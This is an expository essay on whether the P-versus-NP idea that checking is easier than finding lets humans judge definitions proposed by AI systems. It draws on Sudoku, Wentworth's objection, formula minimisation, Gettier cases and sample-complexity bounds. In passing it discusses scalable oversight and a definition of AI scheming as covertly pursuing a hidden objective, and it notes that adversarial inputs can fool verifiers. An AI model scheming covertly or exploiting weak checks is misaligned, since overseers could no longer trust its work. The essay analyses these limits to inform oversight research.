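# The P-versus-NP analogy for checking definitions and where it breaks

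## The argument from P versus NP, applied to definitions

P versus NP is an open question in computer science about whether, roughly, a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Most computer scientists expect the answer to be no, which would mean that some solutions are easy to check but hard to find. Many people have generalized this into the rule of thumb that checking is easier than doing. Some AI safety researchers rely heavily on this rule because it suggests a way for people to supervise AI systems that are better than them at a task.

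Conceptual work is one such job, and much of it consists of proposing definitions, such as what it means for a machine to deceive someone or to have a goal. The Proposer is the person or system that produces a definition, and the Judge is the person or system that decides whether it is acceptable. If judging a definition is like checking a finished puzzle, AI systems could propose definitions and people could keep judging them. Whether the comparison holds depends on mathematical details that the rule of thumb leaves out.

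### P, NP and coNP on a Sudoku grid

A Sudoku puzzle is a nine-by-nine grid with some digits printed in it. The solver fills the empty cells so that every row, column and three-by-three box contains each of the digits 1 to 9 once. With 50 cells empty, there are 9⁵⁰ ways to fill them, roughly 5 × 10⁴⁷. A good solver tries only a tiny fraction of these, but a hard puzzle can still take an evening. Checking a finished grid takes a couple of minutes, because you only have to look for repeated digits in the 27 rows, columns and boxes and confirm that the printed digits are unchanged.

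Complexity theorists care about how this work grows with the size of the puzzle. On a grid with N rows and N columns, where N is a square number such as 16 or 25, the check covers N rows, N columns and N boxes. Each has N cells, so the check covers about 3N² cells, while there are Nᵉ ways to fill e empty cells. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gives the usual convention in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*. An algorithm is efficient if its running time stays below some polynomial in the problem size n, such as n², and inefficient if the time grows exponentially, like 2ⁿ. He compares the gap to the difference between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book.

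P is the class of yes/no problems that an efficient algorithm can answer. NP is the class of yes/no problems whose "yes" answers have a certificate, meaning a short piece of evidence that lets a checker confirm the answer without finding it again. For the question "Does this grid have a completion?", the certificate is the completed grid. Written out, a problem belongs to NP if there is an efficient checker V and a polynomial p such that, for every instance x,

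the answer for x is "yes" ⇔ there is some y, of length at most p(|x|), for which V(x, y) accepts.

Read from left to right, the double arrow means that every solvable grid has a certificate, and from right to left, that no string, however cunningly chosen, will get the checker to accept a grid that has no solution. A Sudoku checker therefore doesn't need information about who filled in the grid, or why.

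coNP is the class of yes/no problems whose "no" answers have a short certificate. Suppose a newspaper prints a puzzle together with its solution and claims that there is no other. "Is this the only solution?" is a coNP question. One reader with a second valid grid settles it with a "no". A "yes" is a claim about every other way of filling the cells, and nobody has found a kind of short certificate that would establish it for puzzles of every size.

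Every problem in P is also in NP, because a checker that can solve the problem itself can ignore the certificate. Aaronson reports that essentially all complexity theorists work on the assumption that NP also contains problems outside P. Nobody has proved this, and there is a million-dollar prize for settling the question either way. He compares P = NP with a world in which anyone able to appreciate a great symphony could also compose one.

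He also retells an early version of the P-versus-NP question, from a 1956 letter from the logician Kurt Gödel to John von Neumann. Gödel asked how fast a machine could find out whether a mathematical statement has a proof of at most n symbols. He thought a fast enough method would let machines completely replace the mathematician's mental effort on yes-or-no questions, but a footnote made an exception for "the postulation of axioms". The search for a proof begins after somebody has decided what to start from, and choosing a definition looks like part of that earlier decision.

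### Three things people call a definition

What a Judge has to check depends on the kind of definition. In a stipulation, a writer announces how she will use a word. An analysis is an attempt to state the conditions under which an existing concept applies, and philosophers call this activity conceptual analysis. An explication, in the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's sense, replaces an inexact concept with a more exact one that serves a purpose better. Carnap's criteria for "better" included fruitfulness.

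Someone compiling a catalogue can define "planet" in it as any body on a certain list. There is little to check except whether the list is clear and whether she sticks to it. Someone analysing what English speakers meant by "planet" in 1990 has a harder job, because the definition has to match the concept's extension, the set of things people applied it to. That set included Pluto, so an analysis that leaves Pluto out has a counterexample, a case that the definition classifies differently from the concept it is meant to capture.

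In 2006 the International Astronomical Union adopted a definition that requires a planet to orbit the Sun, be massive enough to be nearly round, and have cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. Pluto fails the last condition. The definition is wrong as an analysis of how people used the word "planet" in 1990, but it may be a good explication, since the astronomers excluded Pluto deliberately. A Judge can't fault the explication just by pointing out that it excludes Pluto, and has to show that astronomy goes worse with the new concept than with some rival.

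AI safety has current examples of the same confusion. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, counts an AI agent as scheming if it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. The paper notes that other common definitions cover only systems that behave well in training in order to gain power later. If the paper's definition is a stipulation, a Judge has nothing to object to. But the research programme it examines is supposed to end in an estimate of the probability that the next AI agent is not scheming, and people will use that estimate to decide whether to deploy the agent. If the definition draws the line in the wrong place, the estimate could be perfectly calibrated and still miss the danger. So somebody has to judge the definition as an explication, even if it was meant as a stipulation.

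### From puzzles to definitions

Spelled out, the argument for letting AI systems propose definitions runs as follows.

1. Checking a proposed solution is easier than finding one.
2. A good definition is a solution that somebody has to find.
3. So a Judge who could not have produced a good definition can still pick one out when a Proposer offers it.
4. So people can supervise AI systems that do conceptual work, by judging the definitions those systems propose.

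Jan Leike sets out the general argument, without the part about definitions, most fully in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), written when he worked on alignment at OpenAI. "Evaluation is easier than generation" is one of his five reasons for optimism, and the first evidence he gives for it is the belief that P ≠ NP. His other evidence comes from ordinary life: spectators can see who is winning a game that they could never play at that level, shoppers can compare smartphones without being able to build one, and employers judge their staff's work in far less time than the staff spend doing it.

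Leike's most quantitative example is peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. He estimates that writing a paper takes more than 1,000 hours, while four reviews of three hours each take 12. Yet when separate committees reviewed the same papers, they agreed on whether to accept or reject 77 per cent of the time. This somewhat overstates the reviewers' reliability, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree on 62.5 per cent of them. The reviews do contain a signal, as Leike says, but agreement between committees shows only that reviewers can partly predict other reviewers, not that the papers are right.

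Scalable oversight relies on the same idea. It is a family of methods that help a judge evaluate AI output they could not reliably evaluate alone. In recursive reward modelling, people use AI assistants to evaluate the work of other AI systems, and those evaluations become the training signal for harder tasks. Leike says explicitly that this depends on evaluation being easier than generation, because assisted humans would otherwise have no advantage over a generator about as smart as their assistants. He says that debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge, also depends on this "to some extent".

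He does not claim that the rule holds everywhere, or even that he has shown it for alignment research. For example, it is easier to write your own signature than to tell whether a squiggle is your signature, and it is easy to encrypt a picture of a dog but very hard to tell whether a block of data is an encrypted picture of a dog. Inputs built to deceive may also be much harder to evaluate than ordinary ones. He is noticeably more pessimistic about conceptual work than about the rest. He writes that the best available measure of progress there is whether other researchers think there has been progress, and he calls that measure "pretty flawed". Writing definitions is conceptual work, so applying his principle to them means using it where he trusted it least.

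He does have one strong reply. If evaluating alignment research is no easier than producing it, then human research is in trouble too, since a person who found the solution could not convince anyone else that it was one. The same applies to definitions. Philosophers have long judged each other's definitions, and if judging a definition were no easier than producing one, every reader would have to redo the work from scratch. But one could accept this and conclude that philosophy is in that sort of trouble, at least some of the time.

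In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith comes close to that view. He is most hopeful about research that people can evaluate by experiment or by formal methods, and he calls the rest "conceptual alignment research". In a reply on the LessWrong version, he adds that human evaluation has a better track record in sciences such as biology and physics than in philosophy or futurism. He proposes first automating the research that is easy to evaluate, then using the results to help with the conceptual research.

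Bowkis and colleagues refine Leike's distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree about the answers. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, people can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even if they can't say exactly how. The dangerous fuzzy tasks are those where human judgement is systematically flawed, because training an AI system on human approval will then produce the kinds of mistakes that reviewers tend to miss.

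Judging a definition of "deception" involves both kinds of work. Deciding whether one described episode was deceptive may be a bus-like task. Someone who can do that may still not be able to tell whether a definition classifies every episode correctly, including those nobody has described yet.

*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, by the AI researcher Jason Wei, holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Wei considers a task verifiable to the extent that everyone agrees what good solutions are, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result of a check tracks quality closely, and solutions can be ranked. Sudoku does well on nearly all of these conditions, but definitions have trouble with the first, because it requires everyone to agree on what a good definition looks like. Wei also gives cases where a solution is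 harder to check than to propose. "Eat only bison and broccoli" takes a second to propose as a diet and years to test on a population. Definitions are about as short as diets, and it is not obvious whether they too are harder to check than to propose.

### Wentworth's objection

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth disputes the premise that checking is easier than finding. He points out that NP is by definition the class of problems whose solutions are easy to verify. P ≠ NP therefore supports only the conclusion that verification is easier than generation among those problems, and implies nothing about others.

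He then gives a problem where verifying a solution is harder than generating one. Writing a computer program that halts, meaning one that eventually stops running, is trivial. For example, the program can print "hello" and stop. But Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it halts.

The best-known reply in the comments uses the example of making a pile of sand more than six inches tall. The commenter can do this easily by making a twelve-inch pile. Verifying that a pile of 6.0000001 inches qualifies would take very precise instruments and some philosophy about what "tall" means, but a sensible customer would ask for a taller pile instead. Likewise, a customer who wanted a program that halts and received one that searches for a contradiction in arithmetic can send it back and ask for another. To delegate the task, she only needs to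 recognise some good solutions and doesn't have to judge the borderline ones.

Wentworth answered that adversaries are a bigger problem than borderline cases. A verifier has to handle any input, and someone who wants to fool it will search for an input that looks fine but isn't. He says this is why writing secure software is easier than verifying that software is secure. The commenter accepted this but pointed out that once someone has found a security hole, others can usually confirm it quickly, so AI critics could do the finding. A third participant objected that if a critic reports problems one at a time, you never know that none are left. This is the coNP asymmetry again, and it applies fairly strongly to definitions.

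Other commenters thought that the halting example uses "generate" and "verify" in different senses from complexity theory. In NP, "generate" means finding the solution to a problem that somebody else has set, while Wentworth's programmer chooses her own, easy problem. "Verify" means checking an answer with the help of a certificate, which his programmer never supplied. One commenter's example illustrates the point, though it was meant as an improvement on Wentworth's. If someone multiplies two large primes and hands over only the product, the recipient will struggle to confirm that it is a product of two primes, because as far as anyone knows she has to factor it. She can confirm it quickly if she is given the two primes as well.

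This seems right as a point about complexity theory, but it does not help definitions much. A completed Sudoku grid contains everything the checker needs. A halting program is not evidence of its own halting, and a product of two primes does not show its factors. A definition on its own is more like the program and the product than the grid. The words "a planet is a body that orbits the Sun, is nearly round and has cleared its neighbourhood" contain no evidence that this is a good thing to mean by "planet". The Proposer has to supply something extra, perhaps arguments or a set of worked cases. A certificate makes it impossible for a bad answer to pass, and it remains open whether any such supplement does the same.

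The sand reply also assumes that an obviously right definition is available, just as a taller pile of sand is. Some concepts will have one, but for others every definition anyone has proposed is contested, and a Judge who sends back whatever is not obviously right will send back everything.

### The refrigerator

The dispute continued in the comments on Wentworth's later post *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, about his disagreement with Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, over how well delegation works. Wentworth writes in the post that most of the goods in his house turn out on investigation to be bad in ways he had not noticed when he bought them. When a commenter asked whether he expected advanced AI to solve problems outside NP, he replied that most real-world problems are outside NP. He gave the example of shopping for a refrigerator. He wants the one that is best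 by his own long-term values, but he has no idea how to write a formal test that the best refrigerator would pass and all others would fail. A mathematical proof from an AI system would not help either, because it would have to start from assumptions about his values, and he does not understand his values well enough to tell which assumptions are right.

Another commenter agreed that choosing a refrigerator is not in NP but thought this was a misleading way to put it, because complexity classes sort problems by how much computation they need, and a lack of computation isn't what makes choosing a refrigerator hard. Complexity theorists believe that #SAT, the problem of counting how many ways there are to make a logical formula true, also lies outside NP. Yet anyone can describe a method that solves it, though hopelessly slowly, by trying every assignment and counting the ones that work. Choosing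 a refrigerator doesn't have even a slow method, because nobody has written the task down as a formal problem. If somebody could write an efficiently computable function that scores each refrigerator, the task would be in P, since you could score them all and take the best.

The comment about the refrigerator applies unchanged to "the best definition of deception." If we had a function that scored definitions correctly, the Judge's work would be mechanical. Without one, it is premature to say either that the problem is easy to check or that it is hard in the complexity theorist's sense.

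A simplified version of the task is in NP. Given a formal language, a length limit and a finite list of cases already marked "deception" or "not deception", the problem is to decide whether some formula within the limit classifies every case correctly. The formula is the certificate. But someone must first settle the vocabulary and choose and mark the cases, and those steps involve most of the philosophical work.

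Another comment under the same post distinguishes "verification is easier than generation" from "verification is easy". The argument about definitions tends to conflate the two. A refrigerator with hidden faults is evidence against the second claim, but it is evidence against the first only if building a better refrigerator is easier than finding the faults. Concluding from "checking is easier" that the Judge can pick out a good definition requires the second claim, or something close to it. If finding a good definition takes a thousand years and checking one takes a hundred, checking is much easier, but the Judge still could not do it.

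Another critic in the same discussion accused Wentworth of moving from the claim that some properties are hard to verify to the claim that most of the important ones are. Wentworth replied that he was not making the second claim, and that a single hard-to-verify property can be enough to block delegation if safety depends on it. One of his candidates is whether an AI system's notions of "human" or "dead" generalise as ours do. This question concerns the extension of a concept, and a Judge who cannot check it in a definition will gain little by checking everything else.

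For the analogy to work, each ingredient of an NP check needs a counterpart on the side of definitions. The obvious candidates are these.

| Part of an NP check | In Sudoku | Supposed counterpart for a definition | What has to be true for the match to hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instance | The partly filled grid and the rules | The concept to define, and the purpose of defining it | Proposer and Judge face the same question, and it stays fixed while they work |
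| Certificate | The completed grid | The proposed definition, with any arguments and worked cases | The evidence is short and sufficient to confirm the definition |
| Checker | A procedure that looks for repeated digits and altered clues | The Judge, comparing the definition with verdicts on cases and with its purpose | The Judge accepts good definitions and cannot be talked into bad ones |
| Time limit | A polynomial in the size of the grid | The hours or months that the Judge can spend | The merits and faults of the definition show within that time |
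| Meaning of "yes" | The grid has a completion | The definition is correct (an analysis) or better than its rivals (an explication) | Acceptance shows that the definition is good, and not merely that the Judge liked it |

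## Why refuting a definition is easier than confirming it

"This Sudoku grid has a completion" is true as long as one completion exists, so one completed grid settles it. A definition makes a claim of a different shape. Someone who defines a bachelor as an unmarried man claims that every bachelor is an unmarried man and that every unmarried man is a bachelor, including men who have died and men who might have lived. If D is the definition and C is the concept, the claim is

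for every case x: D applies to x ⇔ C applies to x.

The Pope is an unmarried man, but few people would call him a bachelor. If they are right, defining "bachelor" as "unmarried man" is wrong, no matter how many other unmarried men the definition classifies correctly. An ordinary bachelor shows only that the definition works for him.

So "Is D a correct definition of C?" looks like a coNP question, as "Is this the only solution?" was for the newspaper's puzzle. A counterexample is a short certificate for "no", but there is no obvious short certificate for "yes". The proposed definition is part of the question, like the puzzle's printed digits, so the Judge still has to find out whether the answer is "yes".

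### A concept with 30 features

Suppose that whether a statement is deceptive depended on only 30 yes/no features of the situation, and that we knew the right verdict for every combination. Deception would then be a Boolean function, a rule that turns a list of yes/no values into a single yes or no. Its complete table would have 2³⁰ rows, or 1,073,741,824.

A Proposer now defines a statement as deceptive if the speaker believes it is false (feature 1) and intends the listener to believe it (feature 2). Suppose this definition matches the concept in 1,073,741,823 rows and is wrong only in the row where all 30 features are present.

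Someone who knows which row it is can refute the definition in a minute. She reads out the 30 features, points out that the definition gives "yes", and looks up the concept's verdict, which is "no". Someone who doesn't know may have to go through the whole table. At ten seconds a row, without sleep, that takes about 340 years. After a million rows without a mismatch, she has covered less than a tenth of one per cent of the table. (A sample can still tell her something about how often the definition goes wrong, which is a different question from whether it ever does.)

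A computer that has the table for 30 features and checks a million rows a second would finish in 18 minutes. But each additional feature doubles the number of rows. With 100 features, a computer that checks a billion rows a second would need about 40 trillion years.

Whether the Judge can confirm a definition without checking every case depends on what information she has. If she can only ask whether the concept applies to one case at a time, she has to check them all, because the definition might fail in any case she skips. Proving this requires no unproved assumption about P and NP.

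Her task is easier if she has the concept written as a formula. In the example, the formula would be "features 1 and 2, but not all of features 3 to 30", and she could spot the exception by reading it. Exceptions are harder to spot in longer formulas. Deciding whether two Boolean formulas agree on every row is coNP-complete, which means that it belongs to coNP and is at least as hard as every other problem there.

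Sudoku shows why confirming that two definitions are equivalent can be hard. You can write the rules and printed digits of any puzzle as a formula that is true exactly when the cells hold a valid completion. If the puzzle has no completion, the formula is false on every row of its truth table, so it is equivalent to the trivial formula "false". A fast way to check equivalence would therefore also be a fast way to tell whether a Sudoku puzzle of any size has no solution. The same method works for every problem in NP. A Judge can therefore face the full difficulty even when comparing a long formula with the simplest possible definition, "nothing falls under this concept".

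This result from complexity theory concerns how the work grows with length for the hardest formulas. Many formulas that people write are easier, and good software can compare some very long ones. The result also depends on conjectures. Equivalence can be checked efficiently if and only if P = NP. Even if P ≠ NP, every correct definition might have a short proof of its correctness that is hard to find. Ruling that out requires the stronger conjecture that NP ≠ coNP.

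These questions may be settled soon. At the end of November 2026, *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had published competing proofs about "a mathematical cousin" of P versus NP. It also quoted Aaronson, who wrote that for the first time he felt a proof of P ≠ NP was "not far". Nobody had published one by then, and a proof of P ≠ NP would not by itself settle whether NP ≠ coNP.

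### Finding a short definition

The Proposer's task has been easy so far. If the concept already exists as a formula, she can return that formula as her definition, which is correct but useless because it amounts to defining deception as deception. Her task becomes hard when the definition has to be short.

Complexity theorists call this the Minimum Equivalent Expression problem. The task is to decide, given a formula and a number k, whether there is an equivalent formula in which variables occur at most k times in total. Jaakkola (2026), in *Propositional formula minimization is Σ₂ᵖ-complete under many-one reductions*, came to the problem from work on explaining AI classifiers. Suppose a classifier's behaviour can be written as a Boolean formula, and an explanation of it must be correct for every input. Any explanation is then an equivalent formula, and the only thing left to improve is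 how easy it is to understand. One natural measure of that is length, so the best explanation is in effect the shortest correct definition of the concept the classifier uses.

Written out, the question has two layers:

there is a D of length at most k such that, for every case x, D applies to x ⇔ C applies to x.

Problems stated with only "there is", like Sudoku, are in NP, and those stated with only "for every" are in coNP. Problems that put "there is" before "for every" form the class Σ₂ᵖ (read "sigma-two-p"). Even if you guess D correctly, checking that it is correct is still a coNP problem.

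Minimum Equivalent Expression was on a well-known list of open problems in 1979, and people long suspected that it was as hard as anything in Σ₂ᵖ. Christopher Umans proved this in 1998 for formulas that list alternatives, each a list of features that must be present or absent. In *The Complexity of Boolean Formula Minimization*, Buchfuhrer and Umans (2008) proved it for formulas in general.

Their proof shows that the problem is this hard by translating another very hard problem into it. The translation needs answers to several minimisation questions, which left open whether one would be enough. Jaakkola gives a translation that needs only one, in a preprint whose proof he credits to an AI model, GPT-Sol-6.1. If that proof contained a mistake, the 2008 result would still stand.

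With a magic box that instantly determined whether two formulas are equivalent, a Judge could check any proposed definition at once. If the usual conjectures are right, a Proposer with the same box would still have no efficient way to find the short definition. This is about as close as complexity theory comes to a result that good definitions are harder to find than to check. The conjecture needed is roughly P ≠ NP for a world in which everyone has such a box, and it doesn't follow from the ordinary version. Nobody has such a box. Without one, the Proposer's task is very hard, and the Judge's is somewhat less hard but may also be hopeless.

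Refutation is no longer easy if the Proposer claims that her definition is the shortest correct one. To refute this, a critic has to produce a shorter definition, and then somebody has to confirm that it is correct in every case. Explications may well have the same problem, because a claim that one is better than every rival also covers definitions that nobody has written down yet.

The analogy with Sudoku can hold when definitions are written in a more restricted language. *Minimization for Generalized Boolean Formulas* (2011) lists how hard it is to minimise several kinds of formula. Minimisation is NP-complete for Horn formulas, which consist of rules such as "if these features are present, that one is too" or "these features never occur together". A computer can quickly check whether two Horn formulas are equivalent, so a short definition, like a completed Sudoku grid, can be very hard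 to find but is easy to check. If each condition in a formula involves at most two features, even finding the shortest version is easy.

But many concepts can't be expressed in such a language. For example, no Horn formula over the features "she lied" and "she kept quiet in order to mislead him" can express that she did at least one of the two. A definition of deception would probably need a condition like that.

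### Definitions in description logics

The Boolean results treat the concept as a finite table. Researchers have also studied definitions in description logics, which are richer languages for stating how categories and relations are connected, for example in large medical vocabularies. An ontology is a list of such statements. Suppose an ontology states that every parent is a mother or a father, every mother is a parent and a woman, and no father is a woman. Then the mothers are exactly the women who are parents. "Woman who is a parent" is therefore an explicit definition of "mother", which means a phrase in the permitted vocabulary that is provably equivalent to the concept.

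"Mother" is also implicitly definable from "woman" and "parent", because fixing who the women and the parents are determines who the mothers are. *Interpolation in Knowledge Representation* (2025), a survey that uses the same example, discusses when implicit definability guarantees that an explicit definition exists. In a basic description logic called ALC, it always does. So in ALC you can find out whether a definition exists by checking whether the concept is implicitly definable, which is an ordinary question about what follows from the ontology.

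In other description logics the guarantee fails. *Living Without Beth and Craig* (Artale, Jung and colleagues, 2020) gives an example, recast here with people. Suppose an ontology implies that Anna admires herself and that nobody else admires themselves. Anyone who knows who admires whom can pick out Anna. But the language only has phrases like "admires someone who is tall" and cannot express "admires herself", so Anna has no explicit definition in terms of admiration.

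Artale and colleagues then ask how hard it is to decide whether an explicit definition exists. They look at logics with names for individuals, like Anna, or with statements that one relation implies another, such as "if someone is your daughter, she is your child". Checking a proposed definition means working out whether the equivalence follows from the ontology, which takes exponential time in the worst case. Deciding whether any definition exists takes doubly exponential time. Roughly, the first grows like 2ⁿ and the second like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, which for n = 5 are 32 and about 4.3 billion.

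In these logics, checking a definition is provably easier than finding one, whereas the Boolean gap depends on a conjecture. Complexity theorists have proved that a computer can solve more problems when given sufficiently more time. It follows that no exponential-time method can decide in general whether a definition exists, and that no polynomial-time method can check every proposed definition, so checking is infeasible in the worst case.

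The result also implies that some definable concepts have no definition of polynomial length. If they all had one, you could search for it in exponential time by writing out every candidate of that length and checking each, but no exponential-time method works. When a concept has only longer definitions, they can't serve as short certificates, however much time the Judge has to check them.

Deciding whether a definition exists is sometimes no harder than checking one, for example when the Proposer wants to define a category such as "mother" and may use every other word in the ontology. For an individual such as Anna, deciding is still harder than checking, even with every other word available. All of this assumes that the ontology is given and correct, but a Judge of philosophical definitions rarely starts with a list of agreed statements about the concept.

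### Correct definitions that are easy to confirm

A claim about every case can still have a short proof, even when there are infinitely many cases. For example, a whole number is even exactly when it ends in 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. To prove this, write the number as 10a + b, where b is its last digit. Since 10a is even, the number is even exactly when b is.

Some equivalences are hard to prove, but others are easy even when the concept has 30 features. Suppose a concept applies when features 1 and 2 are present, or features 1 and 3, and so on up to features 1 and 30. A Proposer defines it as "feature 1 and at least one of the others". Any Judge who understands "and" and "or" can see that this is correct without checking any of the billion rows.

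In one step of his proof, Jaakkola replaces part of a long formula with something shorter and shows in about ten lines that the new formula is equivalent to the old one. The argument is short because it assumes the hard part, which is that in every possible case, at least one formula from a certain group is true. Checking an assumption of that kind is itself coNP-complete. A Judge who receives a short argument for a definition has to watch for assumptions that are just as hard to check.

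All these proofs also start from an exact statement of the concept. For "even" we have one, "divisible by two". For "deception" or "knowledge", an exact statement is what we wanted from the Proposer. The Judge can compare the definition with her verdicts on cases and with whatever general beliefs she has about the concept, so she is more like the person who goes through the table row by row. She has some advantages over that person, because she can often see that a feature makes no difference, or that a thousand cases are the same case with different names. But those are judgements about the concept too, and they can be wrong.

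### Gettier's counterexample and the repairs

The standard example of all this in philosophy is the definition of knowledge. By the middle of the twentieth century, a number of philosophers had proposed some version of the following. A person S knows that P if and only if

1. P is true,
2. S believes that P, and
3. S is justified in believing that P.

Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, cites recent definitions of knowledge as justified true belief by Roderick Chisholm and A. J. Ayer, and thinks Plato may have accepted one too. He argues in under three pages, using two counterexamples, that the three conditions are not enough for knowledge, though he doesn't dispute that they are necessary.

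In the first story, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The president of the company has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. So Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get the job and has ten coins in his pocket. From this he concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket.

In fact, Smith will get the job, and he also has ten coins in his pocket, though he doesn't know about the coins. So his belief that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket is true, and he has good reasons for it. All three conditions hold. But according to Gettier, this belief isn't knowledge, because the number of coins in Smith's pocket makes it true, and Smith based it on the coins in Jones's.

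1000-Word Philosophy's *The Gettier Problem and the Definition of Knowledge* (2014) classes this as a challenge to the sufficiency of the analysis, because the case fits the definition but is not an example of knowledge. In the Boolean example, it corresponds to a row where the definition gives "yes" and the concept gives "no".

Gettier's refutation is slightly messier than a row in a truth table. He states that he assumes a person can be justified in believing something false, as Smith is about Jones, and that a justified belief passes its justification on to whatever the person correctly deduces from it. Someone who rejects either assumption can say that Smith's belief was never justified, and then the definition also gives "no", so the case doesn't refute it. The reader also has to judge that Smith doesn't know, whereas the value of a Boolean function can be looked up. Researchers have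 since surveyed people to find out how many share that judgement.

A counterexample that is easy to check can still be hard to find. In 1948, Bertrand Russell described a man who looks at a stopped clock just when it happens to show the right time. Russell used the case to show that knowledge is more than true belief. If the man has good reason to trust the clock, the case also shows that knowledge is more than justified true belief, but Russell didn't use it that way. Ayer published his version of the definition in 1956, and Gettier's paper didn't appear until 1963. So the Judge's failure to think of a counterexample is fairly weak evidence that there isn't one.

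Philosophers then tried to repair the definition. In 1963, Michael Clark proposed that the grounds of the belief must all be true, which excludes Smith because he reasoned from the false belief that Jones would get the job. In 1967, Alvin Goldman proposed that the fact must be causally connected to the belief in the right way. This also excludes Smith, since the coins in his own pocket had no influence on what he believed.

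In 1976 Goldman published a case, credited to Carl Ginet, that challenges both proposals. Unknown to Henry, the countryside he is driving through is full of barn façades that look real from the road. By luck, he looks at the only real barn in the area and believes that it is a barn. The barn causes his belief in the usual way, and he doesn't seem to reason from anything false. Yet Goldman and many other philosophers judged that Henry doesn't know it is a barn.

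Other repairs were too strict. One popular idea was that a person knows something only if there is no further truth that would have destroyed her justification if she had learned it. Keith Lehrer and Thomas Paxson discussed a problem for the simple version of this idea in 1969. You see a student you know, Tom Grabit, steal a book from the library. Unknown to you, his mother has said that Tom was miles away and that his twin brother was in the library. Hearing this would have given you reason to doubt what you saw. But the mother is a compulsive liar and there is no twin. It seems that you knew all along that Tom took the book, yet the condition implies that you didn't. Lehrer and Paxson amended it, and the amended version was again a claim about every case.

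In 1983 Robert Shope filled a book, *The Analysis of Knowing*, with proposed definitions of knowledge and counterexamples to them. Most of the counterexamples fit in a paragraph, while the definitions they were meant to refute had grown steadily longer. No repaired definition had won general acceptance by then, and none has since.

Timothy Williamson, in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), took this record as one reason to suspect that knowledge has no analysis of this kind. He may be right, but counterexamples alone can't establish it, because each one refutes only the definitions that misclassify that case. Showing that no definition works would require a counterexample to each possible definition, including those nobody has proposed.

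## Testing a definition on a sample of cases

A Judge can find out whether a definition is often wrong much faster than whether it is ever wrong, which may require checking every case. Suppose she will accept a definition that misclassifies fewer than 1 per cent of cases. Suppose also that the concept stays fixed, that she can draw cases at random from the situations she cares about, and that her verdicts on them are always correct, which is a generous assumption. The analogy with Sudoku is most likely to hold under these conditions.

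Her test is to draw m cases and accept the definition only if it matches her verdict on every one. If the definition errs on a fraction ε of all cases, it passes with probability (1 − ε)ᵐ. That probability falls below δ once m reaches ln(1/δ)/ε. For an error rate of 1 per cent and a 5 per cent risk of accepting a bad definition, this comes to

ln(20)/0.01 ≈ 300 cases.

The number of cases the Judge needs to check doesn't depend on how many features the concept has or how long the definition is. At ten seconds a row, checking the whole 30-feature table would take 340 years, while this test takes 50 minutes. A dishonest Proposer can't improve the odds that a bad definition passes, as long as the Judge draws her cases after the Proposer has committed to a definition.

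The test will also reject some definitions that are good enough. A definition that errs on one case in 1,000 has about a 26 per cent chance of failing. The Judge can reduce that chance by drawing more cases and tolerating a few errors.

### Finding the definition takes more cases

Suppose the Proposer has to find the definition from random cases and their verdicts. Everyone involved knows that the concept is a conjunction over 20 features. An example of a conjunction is "the speaker believes the statement is false, intends the listener to believe it, and is not joking". Each feature must be present, must be absent, or doesn't matter, so there are 3²⁰ possible conjunctions, about 3.5 billion. The Proposer picks a conjunction that fits all the cases it has seen.

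Any particular bad conjunction has at most a 5 per cent chance of fitting 300 cases by luck. But with billions of bad conjunctions to choose from, some may well fit. To be safe, the Proposer needs enough cases that 3²⁰ × 0.99ᵐ is below 5 per cent, and this many will do:

(20 ln 3 + ln 20)/0.01 ≈ 2,500 cases.

Aaronson gives the general version, a theorem that Leslie Valiant published in 1984. If the learner chooses among |H| definitions, one of which is correct, ln(|H|/δ)/ε random cases are enough. The Judge's test is the special case where |H| is 1.

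The 2,500 is an upper bound, so it doesn't show that the Proposer needs more cases than the Judge. That requires a lower bound, and the standard ones use the VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension. The VC dimension of a family of definitions is the size of the largest set of cases on which the family can match every possible pattern of verdicts. For conjunctions over 20 features it is at least 20, because they can match every pattern on a set of 20 cases where case 1 lacks only feature 1, case 2 lacks only feature 2, and so on. For example, if the verdict is "no" on cases 3 and 7 and "yes" on the rest, the conjunction "features 3 and 7 are present" matches. The same method works for any other pattern.

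A family this flexible can force the Proposer to guess. Suppose each of the 20 cases turns up 1 per cent of the time, the other 80 per cent of draws give a case with all 20 features, and coin flips decided which features the concept requires. After 300 draws, each of the 20 cases has a 5 per cent chance of never having come up, so on average about one is missing. The Proposer has to guess the label of a missing case, because the other cases give no information about it, and one wrong guess gives the definition an error rate of 1 per cent. The Proposer makes at least one wrong guess about 39 per cent of the time, and needs 525 draws to bring this down to 5 per cent. So a Proposer who wants to be safe whatever the source of cases needs somewhere between 525 and 2,500 cases, while the Judge needs 300.

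In *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning*, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues used a similar construction to prove a bound for every family of definitions. For a family of VC dimension d, a learner who wants at least 99 per cent confidence needs at least (d − 1)/(32ε) cases, regardless of computing power. They didn't try to get the best constants, and for 20 features their formula gives a minimum of only about 60 cases. But the bound grows with the number of features, so with 1,000 features the Proposer needs at least 3,122 cases, while a Judge who wants 99 per cent confidence still needs only about 460.

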